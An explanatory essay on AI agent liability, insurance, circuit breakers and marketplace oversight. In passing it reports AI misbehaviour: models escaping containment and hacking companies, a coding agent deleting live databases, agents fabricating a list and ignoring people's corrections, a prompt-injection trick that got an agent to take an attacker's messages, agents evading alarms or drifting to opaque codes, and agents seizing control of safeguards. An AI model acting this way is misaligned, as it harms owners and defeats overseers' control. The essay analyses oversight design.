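Ramakrishnan shows in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the problem also affects the largest developers. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since either accident would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might help it avoid liability by persuading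 a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

Most owners of agents have far less to lose. Someone who runs a personal agent may have only a few thousand dollars in savings, and a company could place its agents in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

A court judging negligence considers what a reasonable person could have foreseen. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law fails when a model does something that scientists cannot currently predict or prevent, because the court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

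Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model at all can be careless if there is a substantial risk that it will do unpredictable harm. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan examined, the AI developers said they had taken reasonable precautions, and none had argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. That argument could also backfire, Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, because jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as a sign of inadequate safeguards.

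Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing when a model does something plainly wrong, such as stealing, but less so when harm arises from many reasonable actions. For example, if a court had judged one by one the firms that paused trading in the flash crash of 2010, it would probably have found that each had acted sensibly.

Strict liability would avoid that difficulty. But a firm that cannot tell which of its actions might contribute to a crash can reduce its risk only by running fewer agents or giving them smaller budgets, which also prevents a lot of useful activity.

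Liability can also discourage companies from gathering evidence about risks. If a company tests its product and finds a danger, a victim can later use the results to show that the company knew. The company may then owe punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation to punish and deter. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model or offer it only through its own servers. The servers can log how people use the model, so victims of a cyberattack could more easily prove that the attacker used the model. The developer therefore has a reason to choose the riskier open release.

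Owners of agents would likewise have a reason to keep few logs. Missing logs would also weaken the other safeguards, because reviews, trials and alarms all depend on records of what went wrong. Strict liability might make the problem worse, since a company that is liable regardless of care has even more to lose from proof that it caused the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and calls for regulation in advance. One remedy is to require logs and let courts presume that any logs an owner fails to produce would have counted against that owner.

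### Dividing a loss among many owners

Suppose agents belonging to 100 companies visit a booking website at the same moment. Each sends a reasonable number of requests, but together they crash the site, which costs its owner $1 million. Any 60 of the agents would have been enough to crash it.

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The site would have crashed even if any one of these agents had been absent, so by that test none of them caused the crash. Courts sometimes relax the test when it would leave a group of victims without compensation, as they did for people with asbestos-related cancers. If they did so here, they would have to decide how much each owner pays.

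Suppose further that the site lost many of its records in the crash and can trace only 50 of the owners, of whom 20 are insolvent. The table compares two ways of dividing the loss:

| Rule | Average payment by each of the 30 remaining owners | Amount the site recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $33,333 | $1,000,000 |
| Equal shares | $10,000 | $300,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the site can collect the full loss from any owner it finds, and that owner must then seek the others' shares from them. This protects the victim, but a rich company might pay $1 million even though its agent sent only 1% of the requests. Companies might respond by refusing to let their agents deal with owners who could not pay their share. That would put useful pressure on careless owners but would also shut out small, careful ones.

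Shares based on contribution are fairer to owners. Courts used a version of this in lawsuits over DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. The daughters often could not find out which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's highest court allowed them to claim from each manufacturer according to its share of the market.

This was reasonable because the companies had all sold the same drug. Each agent's contribution is harder to measure, since an agent that spreads a false rumor may do more damage than a thousand that act on it. The main objection, though, is that the victim bears the shares of insolvent or untraceable owners.

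Both rules also give each owner too little reason to take care. Suppose one owner could spend $1,000 on better software and reduce the site's expected loss by $5,000. The owner would save only $50 with equal shares and about $167 on average under joint liability. A court could instead charge each owner for all the harm it could have prevented, but the payments from 100 owners might then add up to far more than the loss.

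Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from corporate law, which holds a company liable as a whole so that victims need not prove which employee was responsible. The agents in a marketplace could similarly be liable as a group. It would be sensible to hold the operator liable, since it sees all the traffic and can limit it. But agents that meet on the open internet have no operator and, unlike a company, no shared money to pay victims, so someone would have to collect that money before the harm occurred.

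### Bonds and compulsory insurance

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit a bond with a third party before they take on tasks with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the victim or into an insurance pool.

A bond large enough to deter serious harm would be expensive. The company in the earlier example needed $62.5 million at stake before it would take the precaution. If the risks are yearly and tying up money costs the company 5% a year, a bond that size would cost it over $3 million a year to prevent $800,000 of expected harm. Bonds are better suited to small, frequent harms. The proposal also requires the overseer to find an agent at fault, and none of the agents that crashed the booking site was at fault.

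Compulsory insurance lets companies share the cost of holding enough money to pay for the harm. Suppose an insurer covers the full $100 million and charges a premium equal to the expected harm. The premium is $1 million without the precaution and $200,000 with it. Even a company with only $20 million in assets would now spend $500,000 on the precaution to save $800,000 in premiums.

But the insurer has to know the probabilities and check that the company took the precaution, so somebody still has to forecast the risk. The insurer must also be able to pay many claims at once. Suppose it insures 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, claims average $10 million a year and rarely exceed $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion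 in one year out of a hundred.

Insurers have started to exclude such risks. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies used to cover many losses from AI because they did not mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" systems that create text, images, code or other content. This definition is broad enough to include most agents built on language models. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that approves an entire defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims.

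Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the AI exclusions. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but that nobody yet knew how broad they would be. In September, Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reported that the market was still split and had no clear standard.

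Insurers also have little experience to guide their prices. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that use AI built by others barely appear in it, though they would own most agents. These companies do suffer losses, as when a coding agent deleted the live databases of PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, uses this case to urge companies to check what their policies cover.

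Some new companies are trying to fill the gap in insurance coverage. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that monitors agents can see whether a customer takes precautions and adjust the premium. But if it monitors only its customers' agents, it will still miss much of the danger from the other agents these interact with.

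A law requiring insurance would in effect ban any agent that no insurer would cover. That might be sensible for an agent that controls a power station, but excessive for one that orders groceries.

### Charging for near misses

Some harms are so large that no insurer could cover them, and there might be no one left to sue. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of such harms before they happen. When a model causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk.

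Suppose a fault in a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100,000 from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. But the developer would pay for little of the damage from a catastrophe, because it would go bankrupt or no court would be left to hear the case.

 Ordinary damages would therefore leave most of that risk out of the developer's calculations. To include it, a court would add

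$100 million / 1% = $10 billion

to the damages for the smaller accident.

The main objection is that a catastrophe may come without a near miss. Weil accepts that the proposal can deter only large incidents that are linked to smaller, more likely ones. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that developers might eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, just as agents can learn to avoid triggering an alarm. He would therefore base damages on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

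A court would then have to estimate both that link and the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it thought the catastrophe ten times less likely, the extra damages would drop from $10 billion to $1 billion. The near miss provides some evidence, but the court would still have to make a forecast.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way to govern advanced AI. He was responding to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who saw liability as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate.

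### The law in late 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. When courts assess this, they must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

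The directive deals with several of the problems above. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but too technically complex to prove. When several companies are responsible for the same damage, each can owe the full amount. Member states may set up compensation schemes for cases where the liable companies are insolvent.

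A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense could excuse some of the least predictable failures. It is harder to use for software the manufacturer can still update, because knowledge gained while the manufacturer controls the product also counts.

Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for property and data used for work. A customer whose agent pays too much for a flight has no claim, and neither does the company that owns the crashed booking site. The directive also excludes free, open-source software that people develop outside a business.

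A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in other claims about AI. The European Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because governments seemed unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Each country's own law still governs those claims. In June 2026, for example, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

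American law is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a claim to proceed on the basis that a chatbot was a product, but courts have not agreed on whether software in general is a product. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped containment and hacked other companies, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law was unclear.

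Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability. For example, a company whose agent helped crash the booking site could not blame the agent for acting on its own, but it could argue that the site would have crashed without the agent.

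## What do trading venues have that networks of AI agents lack?

The owner of the crashed booking site would probably rather have stopped the agents than sued their owners. Stock exchanges have that power over traders. When the market falls far enough, they halt all trading without having to establish who or what is causing the fall. Such a halt depends on six conditions:

- A control point, meaning a place through which all relevant actions pass. Orders have to reach a trading venue's computers before they can become trades.
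- An agreed measure of trouble. The index comes from actual prices, and everyone accepts the same figure.
- Known participants. Researchers could study the 2010 flash crash account by account because the exchange had kept records.
- A safe stopped state. Shareholders still own their shares during a halt, and most can wait 15 minutes to sell them.
- Linked halts. Share options and index futures stop too, so traders can't carry on there.
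- An authority with power to act. The exchanges halt trading under rules that the SEC has approved.

The crypto exchanges lacked the last two in October 2025, when forced sales spread among them.

Whether AI agents meet these conditions depends mainly on who governs them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: a single organization, a marketplace that several organizations share under agreed rules, and the open internet.

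| Condition | One organization | Shared marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control point | The company's own systems | The marketplace's software, unless agents also deal elsewhere | None for everything; payment networks for some purchases |
| Agreed measure of trouble | Whatever the company chooses | Whatever the members agree on | None |
| Known participants | Yes, if each agent has its own identity | Yes, if members must register their agents | Only agents whose owners choose to identify them |
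| Safe stopped state | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Linked halts | Possible across the company | Possible inside, but not in rival marketplaces | None |
| Authority to act | The company | The operator, as far as the agreement allows | None |

### One organization's agents

A company can stop its own agents because it controls the accounts and computers they use, but it has to find them all. An agent may start other agents to do parts of its task, and these may keep running unseen if the company stops only the original agent. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which each agent told to stop passes the order on to the agents it started.

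Suppose one agent starts ten others, and each of those starts ten more, making 111. If each message passing on an order to stop has a 1% chance of getting lost, about two agents on average will keep running. The company therefore needs a list of its agents to check against. It can also give each agent a time limit, so that any agent the order misses eventually stops.

Choosing what to measure is harder. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage lets models from several companies work together. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another model created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Their messages and file searches would have looked like ordinary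 work to a monitor that only counted activity.

A company may also be wrong about which setting it is in. If it builds a customer-service agent to talk to people, and customers start sending their own agents, the company can stop only its own agent.

### A marketplace shared by several companies

The operator of a shared marketplace can block everything that passes through its software, but not what agents send through another channel. The security company Zenity Labs tricked an OpenClaw agent into accepting messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram, a messaging service. The agent and the bot could still exchange messages if the marketplace halted. An agent's owner can reduce this risk by letting it connect only to services on an approved list.

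The operator also needs to know whose agents are involved. If two companies dispute an order, the buyer's log might show 100 units and the seller's 1,000, and neither company could tell whether the other had edited its log. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system, which ties each agent to an owner that others can check, and a shared log in which each company digitally signs the record of its own agents' actions. Only the holder of a secret key can make a digital signature, but anyone can verify it.

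Tomašev and colleagues suggest chaining the entries, so that each contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an entry, the codes no longer match. Signatures and codes show that a record has not changed, but not that it was true to begin with. A company could still leave an action out, though the other side's record would usually reveal the gap.

With such records, the operator can see patterns that no member can. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that shop for household energy or insurance. One seller cuts its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch to it at once. The seller then raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which raises its price too. Each seller sees only its own customers arriving and leaving, but the operator sees the whole cycle and could slow it down.

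The members have to give the operator that power in advance. They should also agree on who bears the loss if a halt turns out to be a mistake, because an operator that might have to pay for every lost sale will hesitate to act.

### The open internet

Nobody can require an agent on the open internet to have an identity, although the technical standards for one already exist. Tomašev and colleagues describe verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about an agent. A marketplace could sign a statement that a seller's agent had completed 500 sales. A buyer's agent elsewhere could check the signature, but the buyer would still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

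Networks of AI agents lack a credential issuer that everyone trusts. Reid and colleagues compare agents with websites, which can get free certificates from a service called Let's Encrypt. No organization does the same for agents. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw, since nobody has a list of everyone who might rely on them. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but then agents that run for months must keep renewing them.

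Without reliable identities, one owner can pretend to be many. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Halting a troublesome agent does little if its owner can return under another name.

Payment networks offer some control over agents. In January 2026 Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in Australia, which lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the customer's bank recognize when an agent uses a customer's card. A card network could therefore refuse agents' purchases for an hour while people went on using their cards. That would stop a wave of mistaken purchases, but not a false rumor or a data leak. Tomašev and colleagues mention a stronger measure, making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Such a law would give companies a reason to register their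 agents, though it would be hard to enforce against someone running an agent at home in another country.

Separate operators could also agree to halt their agents together. Computer security teams already coordinate their responses to attacks, and software registries can withdraw a faulty program. But Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to plan such a halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt and other companies lost business.

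### A circuit breaker for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a circuit breaker for a marketplace of agents. It would watch several signals at once:

- how quickly the number of transactions between agents is rising
- whether one group of agents is taking an unusual share of resources such as computing power
- how fast agents are creating new tools.

The response would depend on how serious the trouble looked, from higher charges or rate limits up to a pause in all non-essential activity.

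This design suits agents better than a copy of the stock market's circuit breaker, because many of the harms agents could cause can't be measured by a price. But the proposal gives no thresholds, and there is no record of ordinary agent activity from which to set them, whereas a stock exchange has decades of daily price changes to draw on.

The restart rules also differ. A stock exchange reopens after a set time, whether or not anyone can explain the fall. Under the proposal, the marketplace returns to full operation only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This prevents a restart into the same trouble, but finding the explanation may take a long time. In the 2010 flash crash, the futures market reopened after five seconds, but regulators needed nearly five months to publish their full account. A marketplace would also need a deadline, after which it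 would reopen slowly under tighter limits even if the cause was still unknown.

### When most alarms are false

Trading venues can measure directly whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, even if people dispute whether a halt will help. A marketplace for agents has to infer trouble from indirect signs, so some of its alarms will be false, and most will be false if real trouble is rare.

Suppose trouble strikes in one minute out of 100,000, or about once every ten weeks. A monitor detects 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of ordinary minutes. The share of alarms that are real is

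(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 in 102. There would be about ten false alarms a week. If each halt costs C, and halting in time averts harm H, then halting at every alarm pays only if H is more than 102 times C.

A higher detection rate would hardly change this, because the monitor already catches nearly everything. Fewer false alarms would change it a great deal:

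| False alarms per 100,000 ordinary minutes | Share of alarms that are real | A halt pays if the harm averted exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 102 times its cost |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 11 times its cost |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 times its cost |

The marketplace can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold, but it will then miss more real trouble. Suppose a stricter monitor catches only 60% of cases but raises one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary minutes. Over ten million minutes, the sensitive monitor catches 99 cases and triggers about 10,100 halts, while the strict one catches 60 and triggers 160. The sensitive monitor is better only if a missed case does more than about 255 times as much harm as a halt.

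Requiring two signals to agree can also help. If each has the original monitor's error rates and their errors are independent, about nine in ten joint alarms are real. But signals of agent activity tend to rise together. For example, when popular concert tickets go on sale, agents both send more messages and spend more money. If the second signal also goes off in half of the first one's false alarms, only about 1 in 52 joint alarms is real.

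Graded responses work better because the first step can be cheap. Suppose slowing the market costs $1,000, a full pause costs $100,000, and only 1 in 102 alarms is real. Slowing the market at every alarm pays if it averts more than $102,000 of harm per real alarm, while pausing every time would have to avert over $10 million. If staff use the slower period to check, and dismiss 95% of the false alarms but none of the real ones, about one in six of the remaining alarms is real. Pausing for those then pays if it averts more than about $600,000 of harm per real alarm. This works only if slowing the market gives staff enough time to check.

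The marketplace's staff must also stay alert through about a hundred false alarms for each real one. Reid and colleagues suggest planting artificial failures among the cases that staff review and measuring how many they catch. Without this test, it would take a very long time to discover that staff had stopped paying attention, because real trouble occurs only once every ten weeks.

### Services that are dangerous to stop

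Some agents do work that should not stop suddenly. The Australian telecommunications company Telstra has tried out agents that detect a network failure and move important services to working equipment. If a breaker stopped them halfway through, customers might lose their connection. A large failure makes repair agents unusually busy, and a sudden rise in activity is one of the signals that would trigger the breaker, so it could stop the agents when they are needed most.

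Tomašev and colleagues exempt essential activity from a full pause, so someone has to decide beforehand what is essential. Owners would have a reason to claim that their agents are essential when they aren't. An essential agent may also depend on ordinary ones. For example, a hospital's ordering agent can't do much during a pause if the agents that quote prices and arrange deliveries have stopped. The marketplace would have to trace these dependencies, and it could test them by pausing small groups of agents on quiet days.

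Exempt agents can malfunction too, so each needs a fallback, such as a simpler program or a person who can take over. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions to people even when agents could make them, which keeps those people in practice. This practice costs money every day, though, and a company may be tempted to drop it after a few years without a serious failure.

Restarting after a pause is also risky, because messages can pile up in the meantime. Suppose a marketplace normally handles 10,000 messages a minute, can handle at most 12,000, and pauses for 15 minutes. If agents keep sending messages at the normal rate, 150,000 will be waiting when it reopens. It can clear only 2,000 of them a minute on top of normal traffic, so the backlog will last another 75 minutes. By then many offers will be out of date. A stock exchange handles its backlog in a single auction, but there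 is no equivalent for thousands of half-finished negotiations about different things. The marketplace could cancel old offers during the pause and readmit agents one group at a time.

### A simulation of AI financial advisers

A marketplace with fewer emergencies has less need to rely on halts. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tested how to prevent one kind of emergency, in which AI agents that manage people's savings all sell at once.

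Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the risk and trades. The underlying price changes come from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' own trades push prices up or down. Half the agents reduce their clients' holdings when prices swing too much. About 30% follow another rule and halve the holdings after a loss of 15%. In the main tests, the agents manage 5% of the market.

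Kohli measured "tail liquidation", the size of fall that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Each safeguard ran on the same prices and clients as the version without it, so chance differences between runs mostly cancel out:

| Safeguard | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Clients spread equally over ten AI model providers | 0% (±5) |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
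| A cap on agents' trading once it passes 20% of market volume | −35% (±4) |
| Varied risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Staged sales, the trading cap and varied risk rules together | −63% (±4) |

Using more providers did not help, because agents that share an opinion mostly sell one company's shares to buy another's. The market as a whole falls when their risk rules make them all move into cash. Many agents sell on the same day if every rule halves a client's holdings after a 15% loss, but the sales are more spread out if the thresholds range from 10% to 20%.

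Part of this result follows from how Kohli built the simulation. The risk rules are separate from the AI models and the same for every provider. If the models decided when to sell, having a variety of providers might matter more. Variety did matter in one test, in which a single provider's agents received falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

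The combination also made emergency action rarer. The cap alone restricted trading on 14.6% of days, or about 37 days a year. With staged sales and varied rules, it restricted trading on 0.7% of days, or about two a year. The safeguards had no measurable cost to clients.

A cap of this kind requires someone to know how much all the agents are trading, including those on rival platforms. Kohli proposes that each platform submit only a total. These totals would be combined so that the supervisor learns the sum for the whole market, with random noise added to protect individual clients. With ten million clients, the noise caused no extra alarms. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it set off the cap on an additional 23% of days.

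These results come from a single independent researcher's model, not from real accounts. The model's agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models, and it leaves out investors who might buy when the agents sell. The 63% reduction stayed between 59% and 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions, but all of them shared the same basic design. The results from a replay of the 2020 crash were less certain. Agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the safeguards and by 2.5 points with them, with a margin of error of 2.6 points on the second figure.

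### How soon will markets need this?

In June 2026, Breeden, of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November her colleague Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity. A circuit breaker could interrupt violent price swings, but it would not detect collusion that never moved prices suddenly or force anyone to buy when trading resumes.

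Fully autonomous trading by firms seems some way off. Breeden, citing a review of practitioners' views, said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. Private investors may adopt autonomous trading sooner. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions, although asking for advice is different from letting an agent trade.

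### Many agents or one powerful system?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a market of many agents may be easier to govern than a single very powerful AI system. Nobody can fully read what happens inside a large model, and it may have no internal point where an operator could intervene. In a market, the operator can record what agents send one another, charge for it, slow it down or block it. The operator can also divide the market into parts and force any contact between them through a monitored gateway.

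The argument is convincing for the kind of market they propose, which has registered agents, controlled connections to the outside and an operator with power over both. It does not apply to the open internet, which has none of these. It also assumes that people can understand the messages. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift from ordinary language toward shorter codes simply because these are more efficient. An operator could then record every message without knowing what the agents had agreed.

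Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a central operator creates a further risk. Whoever gained control of the agent register and the circuit breaker, whether a powerful company or a group of agents, could switch off the safeguards or use them against everyone else. The researchers call for several independent overseers with authority to intervene. Having several makes it harder for any one overseer to misuse a halt, but it slows every halt if they must all agree first.
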